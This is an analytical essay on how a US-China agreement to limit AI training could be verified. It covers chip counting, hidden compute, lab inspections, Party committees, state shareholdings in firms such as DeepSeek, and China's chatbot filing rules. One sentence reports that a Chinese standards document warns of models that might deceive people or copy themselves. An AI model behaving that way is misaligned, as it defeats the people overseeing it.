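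Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Party control could help Beijing supply both. But inspectors at Alibaba would learn nothing about a military data centre unless the agreement let them go there too. Draft treaties such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) have to deal with that problem.

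Beijing would also find it hard to blame its companies for refusing inspections. If Alibaba turned inspectors away, Washington could reasonably assume that the leadership had allowed it. The refusal would not prove that Alibaba was hiding a forbidden training run, because governments have other reasons to keep foreigners out of data centres, such as protecting military and commercial secrets. War on the Rocks, an American security publication, suggests a more modest bargain in which the two countries accept limited monitoring to warn each other of dangerous advances, but no caps. Beijing would have less to gain by cheating on that bargain, though it would also have promised much less.

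## The case that inspecting chips and labs matters more than who controls the firms

Negotiators could also assume that Beijing will cheat if it can, and look for terms under which cheating would gain it little. Cold War arms control eventually worked this way. American inspectors counted Soviet missiles and didn't need to trust the Soviet Communist Party.

For AI, inspectors would mainly count chips. They would check that a country used its declared data centres only as it said, and that it had no large undeclared ones. On this view, the Party's control over Alibaba or DeepSeek matters less than whether foreigners can account for the chips. If they can, a company secretly ordered to break the limit would not have enough chips to do so.

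### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would cover runs as large as those used to train some models already in public use, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep producing more capable models from runs of the same size.

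Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would then monitor how owners used the chips. A later MIRI essay adds that inspectors could film chip production and count components at each stage, including defective ones. It argues this is feasible because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

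China's own chipmakers are an exception, as the essay acknowledges. Nvidia's and TSMC's records cannot show how many chips a Chinese factory has made for Huawei, so inspectors would need to get inside the factory. This gap is small for now if McGuire is right that China's chipmakers produce little computing power.

The essay gives a rough guess that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape the search worldwide. Owners might hide chips before the agreement began, or buy gaming chips and modify them. According to the essay, the hidden stock would probably shrink as chips wear out, but nobody knows how large it would be at first.

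### Plan A and its missing 1.5%

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a rival design in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a fictional history in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies keep training better models, but in data centres that both governments can audit, and within a limit that the two countries raise together. The group estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments will do something like this.

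Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains the checks in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed sites. Most existing chips are easy to find because they are in enormous data centres. Customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead inspectors to most of the others. Alexander reports that the scenario's team expects these methods to trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that big companies' large data centres hold about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress.

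Alexander concludes that the United States could audit at least 98.5% of China's chips. The scenario's supplement on covert projects instead gives its estimate as a share of the world's compute. It estimates with 80% confidence that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total without giving Washington unambiguous evidence.

The difference matters because China owns only a fraction of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a Chinese stock of about two million. The growth rate in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier work from Kokotajlo's group, implies a world stock of about 18 million then. On those figures, 1.4% of the world's compute would be about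 an eighth of China's.

The authors still think a hidden project of this kind would fail. In their scenario, China puts smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station and assembles about 500,000 H100-equivalents. By then the world has about 200 million, and around half of those are used for AI research and development, so the open projects have about 200 times as much compute for research. Alexander says the authors calculate that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

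Kokotajlo defends the estimate by arguing that anyone who thinks 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to produce it within months if there is no deal. That is a good reason to want an agreement, but it is less reassuring to a government that has already signed one, because if AI can advance quickly on little compute, a small number of missing chips becomes dangerous.

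A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection to the scenario, which puts a covert project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. The reader argued that China might gain simply from slowing America down. That helps explain why Beijing might sign, but it is a weaker reason to cheat, because honest compliance would slow America just as much without the risk of getting caught.

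### What the escaped chips could train

At the low end of MIRI's range, a covert project would be a minor nuisance, because 10,000 H100s running at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier would need about eight years to reach the invented cap of 10²⁷ operations. At the high end, it would be a serious breach, because 500,000 H100s would reach the cap in 58 days.

A comparison with today's largest runs has to be rougher, because leading developers rarely publish their size. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, needed about 300 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 214,000 H100s. The paper's projections for electricity use and efficiency imply that the leading machine's performance grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. On that trend, the largest machine in December 2026 would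 match about 1.1 million H100s. The last row of the table assumes that a developer uses the whole machine for one run, which probably overstates the size of a real run.

| Chips, in H100-equivalents | Power needed | Operations in 100 days | Time to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (low end of the MIRI guess) | 14 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 12 days |
| 500,000 (high end) | 700 MW | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 6 hours |
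| 1.1 million (estimated largest machine, December 2026) | about 900 MW | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 hours |

The escaped chips could therefore do between about 1% and 45% of the computation of a very large current training run in the same time. At the high end, a covert project could match the whole run in about 220 days if it could gather the chips in one place or link them well enough to work as one machine. It would also need chips for the experiments that come before a big run.

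How much hidden chips matter depends on how much computing power everyone else uses. MIRI's draft caps lawful training at 10²⁴ operations, which even 10,000 hidden chips could exceed in three days. Under Plan A, the open projects keep growing, so the same hidden chips fall further behind each year. Plan A can therefore work with more chips missing, but it also allows much more powerful AI.

If inspectors miss a fixed percentage of the world's chips, the number they miss grows with the total stock. *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and 1.5% of that would be 1.5 million, more than the estimated size of today's largest machine. Delay would therefore make the search harder even if inspectors remained as good at it as they are now.

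### Research that needs few chips

Counting chips does little to stop people from inventing better ways to use them. The MIRI essay cites early research finding that developers tested about two-thirds of recent innovations on less computing power than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also needed fewer than 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could perform in 18 days. According to the essay, chip controls alone would prevent only about a third of this progress.

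MIRI proposes inspecting the labs as well as the chips. The United States and China would each place a few auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research, with enough access to confirm that those organisations had moved on to permitted work. The essay compares this with American nuclear power plants, which must each have two resident government inspectors. For training runs above 10²² operations, developers would submit their code, and inspectors would check that it used only methods on an approved list. A researcher working in secret could invent a new method on a few chips but couldn't test it at scale on monitored ones.

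The author also suggests watching the most important researchers, and guesses that progress in methods might fall to a third of its present rate if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI. This assumes that people do most of the research. The author concedes that verification would get harder once AI systems could do the research, and Amodei's September essay said AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. An inspector can interview an engineer about the past month's work, but a thousand copies of a model running on hidden chips would be much harder to find.

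Plan A relies less on resident auditors. Kokotajlo worries that a company could do forbidden work between monthly visits, or pass off dangerous research as harmless. He wants companies to publish records of how they train their models as the work happens, so that rival firms and outside experts can look for violations. The models would stay private.

Opening labs to foreign inspectors or publishing their research could help someone cheat. One critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted Chinese officials and researchers always present in American labs, and Americans in Chinese ones, with strict limits on publishing what they learned. Another participant replied that if anyone then found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and each could use it in secret. Publishing the method would give it to everyone else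 too. Inspecting labs therefore works best while dangerous AI still requires a great many chips, because knowing the method is then not enough to build it.

### Equipment that isn't ready

Much of the equipment for checking what chips are doing doesn't exist yet. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that technology for monitoring Plan A's data centres would take one or two years to prepare. According to the MIRI essay, chips that can securely report what kind of work they are doing will probably take years to develop.

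Until the equipment is ready, the two governments could switch chips off and check that they draw no power. This would be simple to verify but very expensive, because the chips would also stop serving customers. A cap signed now would depend on either such shutdowns or imperfect inspections.

### When a country wants to leave

Monitoring can show that a country is breaking an agreement, but it cannot make the country stay in. Alexander notes that Russia and the United States maintained their START nuclear treaties for decades before the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The United States abandoned the Iran deal, so authoritarian governments are not the only ones that leave agreements.

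A country that left the deal would also keep its declared chips. China's stock of roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 was four times the top of MIRI's guess for chips hidden worldwide, so if Beijing expelled the inspectors, its declared chips would matter more than any it had hidden. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that Plan A would make this worse, because years of building data centres while forbidding the most dangerous research would leave a large stock of compute ready for a race. That race would then go much faster than if there had never been a deal.

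The plan would remedy this by letting each country destroy the other's new compute. Chips could stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival government. Or America could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's with less risk of a wider war. Kokotajlo wants destruction to have such serious consequences that a government would choose it only to prevent something worse.

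*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether this would reliably deter anyone. A government can detect incoming missiles with radar, but it would have to rely on a panel of experts who disagreed with each other to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. The essay also criticizes Plan A for having no procedure to settle disputes before they reach that point. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators approve, American regulators object, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other by phone. In the comments, one of Plan A's authors welcomed a better procedure but maintained that even this loose arrangement would be better than none.

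MIRI would also allow the coalition to destroy AI infrastructure as a last resort. In both designs, inspection provides a warning, and safety depends on whether governments act on it. Partial versions may still be useful. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), thinks verification and strong transparency would help a lot even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly.

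### What inspectors still need from Beijing

Besides access to state and military sites, inspectors need people who can challenge what the regulator tells them. Under Plan A, the public in both China and America would see what regulators are doing and why. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan who once worked for the British government, asked whether its authors knew how the Chinese state works. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies to that passage by explaining why China would want a deal, which doesn't answer his question. Foreign experts could still study whatever records Chinese companies published, but a Chinese engineer who noticed something missing might not be free to say so.

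The accuracy of the first declaration of chips also depends on the government's honesty. In 1992, North Korea declared its plutonium to nuclear inspectors. Their samples suggested that it had made more than it admitted, and when they asked to see two suspected waste sites, it refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chips leave no comparable chemical trace, so inspectors would have to check a Chinese declaration against sales records, factory output and electricity use.

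Even if the Chinese government were honest, its declaration might be wrong. Kokotajlo points out that because of smuggling, it may not know where all its chips are, and that Washington would be unlikely to believe this explanation. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, but their owners have reason to hide how they got them. Party control could make an agreement easier to verify if Beijing used it to offer these owners an amnesty and punish those who still failed to register.

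Informants are harder to replace. MIRI's draft relies partly on whistleblowers and interviews, but Chinese secrecy law gives insiders strong reasons to stay silent. Inspectors would need informants least when looking for a site with 500,000 chips, which would use as much electricity as nearly 600,000 households. A site with 10,000 chips would use as much as about 12,000 households and could be mistaken for a factory. A team testing new methods on 16 chips would be almost impossible to detect from its electricity use, so inspectors would probably learn of it only if someone told them.

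## What Party committees and state shareholdings can do inside AI firms

An engineer who doesn't dare tell a foreign inspector about a hidden experiment might still tell the Party, which has members throughout China's big technology companies. State funds also own parts of several AI developers. How much this helps Beijing depends on what a Party committee is allowed to do, which part of a company a state fund has invested in, and what rights its shares carry.

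### The powers of a Party committee

Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) provides for Party organisations in companies and obliges each company to give its Party organisation the "necessary conditions" for its activities. The Party's constitution, in the English text in China Daily (2023), requires any enterprise with three or more full Party members to form a Party organisation. A small company may have only a branch, while a big one has a committee with many branches under it. Party members in the company elect the committee for three to five years, and a higher Party body has to approve the secretary who leads it.

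In a state-owned company, the Party committee helps run the business. The Party's *Regulations on the Work of Grassroots Organizations of State-owned Enterprises*, which Xinhua published, require a committee in companies with more than 100 Party members. The committee usually has five to nine people, and the chairman of the board normally serves as its secretary. It must discuss strategy, major reforms and other important business before the board or the managers decide. Committee leaders who also sit on the board have to carry out the committee's decisions there. If a state-owned company planned to break a cap on training, its committee could therefore stop the plan before the board voted. The rules also allow a temporary research team to have its own Party organisation, whose leaders are chosen by a higher Party body. This arrangement would suit a classified project.

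The Party constitution gives a committee in a private company a smaller role than one in a state-owned company. The committee carries out Party policy, "guides and oversees" the company's compliance with the law, leads the trade union and looks after the interests of everyone involved. These duties don't include approving budgets or deciding strategy. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other five developers are not state-owned, so formally their committees have only these duties.

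If China wrote a training cap into law, even a private company's Party committee would have a duty to watch for violations. It could report them upward, because lower Party bodies must report on their work to higher ones and ask them for instructions. Once a higher body decides, the lower one must obey and keep any disagreement private. New members swear to carry out the Party's decisions and protect its secrets, and that oath would bind them whether Beijing was enforcing the cap or secretly breaking it.

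### Who would hear about a training run?

*Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) cites official figures showing that Chinese private companies had 1.6 million Party cells by 2023. It also reports expert estimates that nearly every technology company has at least one. Alibaba had 200 cells and more than 7,000 Party members as early as 2018. At a company like that, some Party member would very probably hear of a training run on 290,000 chips, because it would involve engineers, purchasing staff and electricity contracts, but a test on 16 chips might involve nobody outside a small research team.

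Von Carnap says ByteDance at first resisted having Party cells. Its Party secretary, Zhang Fuping, has also been its editor-in-chief, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024) by Sayari, an American company that sells corporate data. Combining the two jobs makes sense if the Party's main concern is what users read and watch, but it doesn't suggest that the secretary closely follows how models are trained.

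Less is known about Baidu and DeepSeek. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, has held a seat in a national political body, which gives him a personal connection to the Party-state but is little evidence about Baidu's Party committee. DeepSeek would have to form a Party organisation once three of its employees were full Party members. There seems to be no public information on how many members it has, or whether any of them work on training models.

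The people who decide what to train mostly seem to be outside the Party. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of company ownership by the data firm WireScreen, uses an earlier list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. The list marks only seven as Party members, and they are officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. Party discipline would not bind the rest, although the state can pressure them in other ways.

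Committee members also depend on the company for their salaries, and some may own shares in it. This creates a principal-agent problem, because a secretary who reported a forbidden training run would put colleagues' jobs and the company's future at risk, and superiors might never find out about a run that nobody reported. Von Carnap adds that some Party cells help their companies get state money, which gives managers a reason to welcome them and the members a reason to keep managers happy.

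None of these numbers measures how much a committee changes what a private company does. Researchers could test this by comparing companies that have a committee with similar ones that don't, but hardly any Chinese technology companies still lack one. They could instead compare the same company before and after it set up a committee, but companies often do this while they are growing fast and drawing more attention from regulators, which could change their behaviour anyway. For a training cap, the most useful evidence would be a case in which a committee reported a profitable project to the authorities and the company dropped it.

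### How a golden share works

A golden share gets its special rights from the company's charter. Xi's reform programme proposed such shares for media companies in 2013, and in 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told online news providers to introduce them. In the cases that Sayari traced through company records, the purchase usually goes like this:

1. The regulator controls an investment fund, the China Internet Investment Fund, which owns several smaller companies.
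2. One of those companies buys about 1% of a technology group's subsidiary in mainland China. It doesn't buy into the parent company, whose shares may trade abroad.
3. The subsidiary appoints a new director with ties to the regulator.
4. The charter gives that director a say, and sometimes a veto, over particular decisions.

In January 2023 a company belonging to the fund bought 1% of Guangzhou Antler, an Alibaba subsidiary. The regulator used the stake to tighten its control over content at Youku, a video site, and UCWeb, a browser. Guangzhou Antler's new director, Zhou Mo, had the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator.

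ByteDance's deal came earlier and went further. In April 2021 another company linked to the fund bought 1% of Beijing Douyin Information Service, formerly Beijing ByteDance Technology. Wu Shugang, who had worked for the regulator and monitored online commentary, joined the board. The charter gives Wu a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the division of profits, and a vote on the group's top three executives and their pay.

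The rights that come with state shareholdings vary from company to company. When Beijing's state broadcaster bought 1% of a subsidiary of Kuaishou, a video platform, Kuaishou said the broadcaster had no veto over its business.

At Alibaba, such a director probably wouldn't find out about a training run through this stake. Alibaba develops its Qwen models in a different part of the group from Youku and UCWeb, and having a say over a video site doesn't give the director authority over a data centre.

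ByteDance is harder to judge. A director with a say over investment plans should see a proposal to spend billions on chips if his company is the one buying them, but the group could buy them through another subsidiary. The state's interest in ByteDance seems to have extended to its software as well as its content. Media reports cited by Sayari connect the state's purchase of its stake with the first Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok, and say that Beijing wanted to keep control of the app's recommendation algorithm. If so, the regulator already cared about one of ByteDance's AI systems, though for reasons unrelated to limiting its abilities.

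Sayari found in 2024 that the Chinese government had used golden shares mainly in media and content businesses, and thought the government could extend them to other kinds of business. A 1% stake in the company that owns a developer's training clusters, with a veto over very large runs, would be a much better tool for enforcing a cap. Foreign governments could ask Beijing to buy such stakes as part of an agreement, but they still would not know what the director appointed by the state reported, or to whom.

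### Where the state's money is

The state invests much more than its golden shares alone would suggest. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data firm Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, as Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. Committed capital is money promised to funds, which then buy stakes in mostly unlisted companies. The state's money comes from national and local funds and state-owned companies, and some of it passes through privately managed funds.

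That doesn't mean the state owns 90% of China's AI companies. Alibaba and Tencent can fund their models with profits from shopping, games and advertising, and Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund financed DeepSeek for its first three years. Even when an investor puts money into a fund, the fund's manager usually votes the shares it holds.

The state can own part of an AI lab without having much say in its decisions, as Moonshot shows. WireScreen found no government body among the 13 direct shareholders of Moonshot's main Chinese company in August 2026. When it traced those shareholders' own investors, it found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1%. The national pension fund had the largest stake, 7.4%, and Shenzhen's finance bureau had 2.7%. The founder, Yang Zhilin, held 51.8%. The 18 bodies would struggle to act together because they have different purposes and each invests through at least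 one other fund, and a pension fund invests mainly for returns.

At Zhipu, the state's part is easier to see. Its share prospectus shows that government bodies held 4.9% and Tsinghua University another 3.5%.

State money could give Beijing another way to influence AI companies. If the state supplies most new investment, a company that defied Beijing might be unable to raise money again. This threat should work best on young developers that regularly need cash for chips. It would work slowly, though, because a company that had already raised enough for a forbidden training run could finish it before the money ran out.

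### DeepSeek takes the state's money

DeepSeek is a good test of how much influence state money buys, because it first took outside investment in June 2026 and had taken far more by the end of October. The first round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Some people had expected the government's main chip investment fund to lead that round, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang, led it himself with about 20 billion yuan of his own money (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

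The terms also favoured Liang. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*, outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages. They got no votes and could not sell for five years. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, instead bought shares in DeepSeek directly, with votes and without the five-year restriction.

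The state had therefore obtained something that Tencent, which invested ten times as much in the round, had not. But WireScreen put the fund's stake at only 0.28% in August, against 81.6% for Liang, so Liang could outvote the fund in an ordinary shareholder vote.

A direct stake might still be useful as a source of information. Chinese company law lets shareholders in this type of company ask to inspect its accounts, which would show large purchases of chips and electricity. An investor in Liang's partnership has no direct right to ask DeepSeek for its accounts. It is not publicly known whether the fund has ever asked to see them.

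Liang's bargaining position became clearer in July, while he was negotiating the second round. After remarks attributed to him about China's dependence on Nvidia chips spread online, DeepSeek told investors it was suspending the deal. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that his frustration over the leak was part of the reason. Investors waited, and by October the company had raised twice as much as in June.

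The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* emphasised that powerful state-backed institutions had invested. According to Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology outlet that summarised the report, state investors supplied 27% of the money, compared with 2% in June. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
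|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | about 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' part of the money | 2% | 27% |
| National AI fund | about 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Votes for other outside investors | none | none |

The increase looks smaller as a share of the company. State investors' 27% was about 28.5 billion yuan, which bought around 4.6% of DeepSeek at the new valuation. Almost all of that stake came without votes, since *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026), a report on Hangzhou's city news site, says the second round kept the first round's separation of investment from voting rights. The investors' partnership holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. Its manager is Hangzhou Chengce, a company in which Liang owns 99%.

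The registration records list 31 investors in the partnership, but not the national AI fund, so the fund probably bought shares directly again. Tencent put in 10 billion yuan and holds 9.5653% of the partnership, which implies that the partnership raised about 104.5 billion yuan. The whole round raised 1 billion more than that, which matches the amount the fund reportedly invested. If the fund did buy directly, its direct stake has grown to about 0.4%. Liang's direct stake would have fallen to roughly 67%, assuming he bought nothing in this round, but he also controls the partnership.

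The other state investors seem to have had little success in asking for more. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports that DeepSeek vetted its investors and gave them little information. Some asked for better terms through the funds they were investing in and were told there was nothing to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to join such a structure. The national AI fund may therefore have received special treatment in June, in the form of direct shares, because its rules required them and not because Beijing wanted a say in the company.

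DeepSeek's planned share listing in Shanghai could change more than the state's investment has. A listed company has to publish its accounts and major contracts, so foreigners as well as officials could see roughly how much DeepSeek was spending on compute. They could not rely on these disclosures to find a secret project, because Chinese listing rules let companies leave out state secrets.

### The finding that the state rarely controls AI companies

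DeepSeek is an unusual company with an unusually rich founder, but broader evidence also suggests that the state is mostly a minority investor in AI firms. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examined 15 companies that the government had named "AI National Champions", using company charters, annual reports, government contracts and policy documents. It found that the state's average stake in these companies was 6.17% at the end of 2024.

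Even that average overstates the state's typical holding. Ten of the 15 companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, had no state shareholding. Without Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker that was 41.6% state-owned, the average falls to about 3.6%.

Cheng and Lim argue that the state gets a voice in major decisions through board seats, golden shares and founders' political ties, but leaves the daily running of the business to managers. Their most relevant example for a training cap is iFlytek, a speech-recognition company. A China Mobile subsidiary owned about 12% of iFlytek by 2021. The subsidiary could nominate a board director and a member of a strategy committee that advises on major investments and research priorities. That committee member would have a good chance of hearing about a huge training run in advance. China Mobile now also indirectly owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek,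 but has no vote there. A state company's stake in a developer therefore doesn't by itself show how much it can see of the developer's work.

Their findings on the state's other two roles, as regulator and buyer, support the same conclusion. As regulators, local governments often use subsidies, tax breaks and lenient enforcement to get companies to follow national goals, and the companies help shape the rules. This works well when Beijing wants companies to build more AI. But a cap would require companies to give up something they want, and a city would have to pay them a great deal to make up for it. As a buyer, the state signs contracts that restrict how companies can use its data, but companies often train on other data instead, so access to government data gives the state less leverage than it might seem. A government contract would, however, be one way to pay for a secret project.

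Cheng and Lim's study covers champions the government chose between 2017 and 2019, before chatbots took off, so it leaves out ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. It also measures state ownership only at the parent or main operating company, so it counts Alibaba and Tencent as having none, even though a state fund has golden shares in their subsidiaries. Their claim that the state rarely controls AI companies through ownership still looks right, but the study is much weaker evidence of whether Beijing could get its way by other means.

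### Finding, stopping or ordering a training run

Party committees are the best of these instruments for learning about a training run, because they have members at many levels of a big company and a duty to report upwards. A state-appointed director comes second, but could be better placed than the committee if the board had to approve the spending on chips. Ordinary state investors come last. At DeepSeek they invested billions of yuan and, with the possible exception of the national AI fund, got little information in return.

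These instruments rank differently for stopping a training run. A golden share with a veto would be the strongest, but only if the veto covered training and the state held the share in the right subsidiary. No known golden share clearly meets both conditions. A private company's Party committee has no formal power to halt a run. It could only alert officials, who would then have to use licences, travel limits or other outside pressure. State investors could refuse to provide more money, but probably too late to stop the run. The national AI fund, with 0.4% of DeepSeek, could not outvote Liang.

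Ordering a run in secret requires different powers. The veto that comes with a golden share cannot start a project, so the share would be of little use beyond keeping the board quiet. State money would be more useful, because it could pay for the chips or for a new company set up only for the run. Party members could staff the project under their oath of secrecy. All this would be easiest in a state-owned company, where the Party committee can make the decision before the board meets.

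At a private developer, the leadership would still need the agreement of the person in charge, who at DeepSeek is Liang. His majority keeps the state from outvoting him, but it also means Beijing would have only one person to persuade. If he agreed to a secret run, the other investors would have no votes to oppose it and might never hear about it.

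## What licences, travel approval and investment orders can do

Beijing can put pressure on an AI company without owning shares in it or working through a Party committee. Officials decide whether the company may offer its chatbot to the public. They can also influence where its researchers travel, whose money it accepts and what technology it sends abroad. The government has used all these powers in the past three years, but it has published rules for only some of them.

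### How a chatbot gets approved

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes ordinary chatbots. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the filed services.

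The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The company assesses its service against a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.
2. It files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China and the service itself with the regulator's provincial office. The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing".
3. Officials review the papers and question the model.
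4. The national regulator adds the service to a public list.
5. The company displays the model's name and filing number in its product.

An app that merely calls on a model already on the list needs only a simpler registration with the local regulator.

The assessment covers the training data, the model's answers and the safeguards around the service. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of the questions on a list it should answer. Companies also have to assess the supply chain for their hardware and software, and officials could learn something about their chips from this. The document advises companies to watch for models that might deceive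 people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these risks.

Political content gets most of the attention. The Carnegie Endowment reports that specialised teams from the regulator concentrated on how models handle politically sensitive questions. AI Safety in China summarises a report by a government research institute, which found that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious use.

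| Period | Generative AI services filed |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 |
| 2025 | 446 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 |
| Total | 1,245 |

The first two figures come from the Carnegie Endowment and the third from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and the figure for 2026 is the difference. Another 955 apps had completed the simpler registration by the end of October.

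Beijing city officials said in February that they had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies individually, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Other cities may be slower.

Much less is known about failures, because the regulator's notices count only the services that passed. A company that fails cannot lawfully open its service to the public, but it can correct the problems and try again. If it launches anyway, the regulator can issue a warning, order changes and suspend the service.

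### Why a release licence is a weak training cap

The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company could therefore carry out the 10²⁷-operation training run from the earlier example, use the model to write code and design its successor, and file nothing. It could also train a smaller model on the large one's answers, a technique called distillation, and file only the smaller one. Even if it filed the large model, officials would see the model only after training was over.

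The filing system would still discourage some forbidden runs, because most companies train models to sell them. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $1.4 billion, and a company that couldn't release the model would struggle to earn that back. This deterrent weakens as models become more valuable for a company's own research.

Regulators have already used approvals to slow another kind of AI on safety grounds. According to The New York Times, Chinese carmakers expected permission for some autonomous driving systems in 2025 and were preparing to mass-produce cars with the necessary equipment. Then three university students died in a crash while using a Xiaomi car's assisted-driving mode, and regulators slowed the approvals. This shows that Beijing will sometimes delay a valuable AI product because it is dangerous. But the delay came only after people had died, and carmakers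 could keep developing the systems in the meantime.

The filing system would do little to hide a breach by the state. Officials could let a favoured company skip filing, but a model used only inside the company wouldn't have to be on the public list anyway, so foreigners could learn nothing from its absence.

### Have new rules reached training?

China still had no national AI law in early November 2026, Caixin reported. The legislature had put one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had not published a draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A new article in the Cybersecurity Law calls for better prevention of AI risks but gives companies no detailed duties. Legal scholars have written drafts, some of which propose licences for high-risk AI. Scholars at Nanjing University would leave the details to later rules, according to AI Safety in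 China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

The government's plans could eventually go further. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which would normally include training. Developers would also have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Phoenix AI Research Institute's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). But Wang also promised transition periods and "sandboxes" where companies could experiment under looser rules, and did not mention a limit on training.

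Officials are also paying more attention to dangerous capabilities. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported in September that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks. Around the same time, TC260 issued a third version of its AI safety framework. The previous version, which was voluntary, recommended "circuit breakers" under human authority. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes a separate draft standard that would sort AI applications into five security levels, partly by how capable and autonomous they are. But the state-led safety benchmark described in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) is aimed at more familiar problems, such as data leaks and invented answers.

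Beijing could add tests for dangerous capabilities to its existing system. *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears, 2026) suggests that companies could disclose their models' hacking abilities and autonomy when they file, and report again after retraining. Officials would need new standards for what triggers a review and what evidence to demand, but no new legal theory. Hogue-Spears expects the government to use such powers to control who gets access to models, and sees little evidence that it would halt development.

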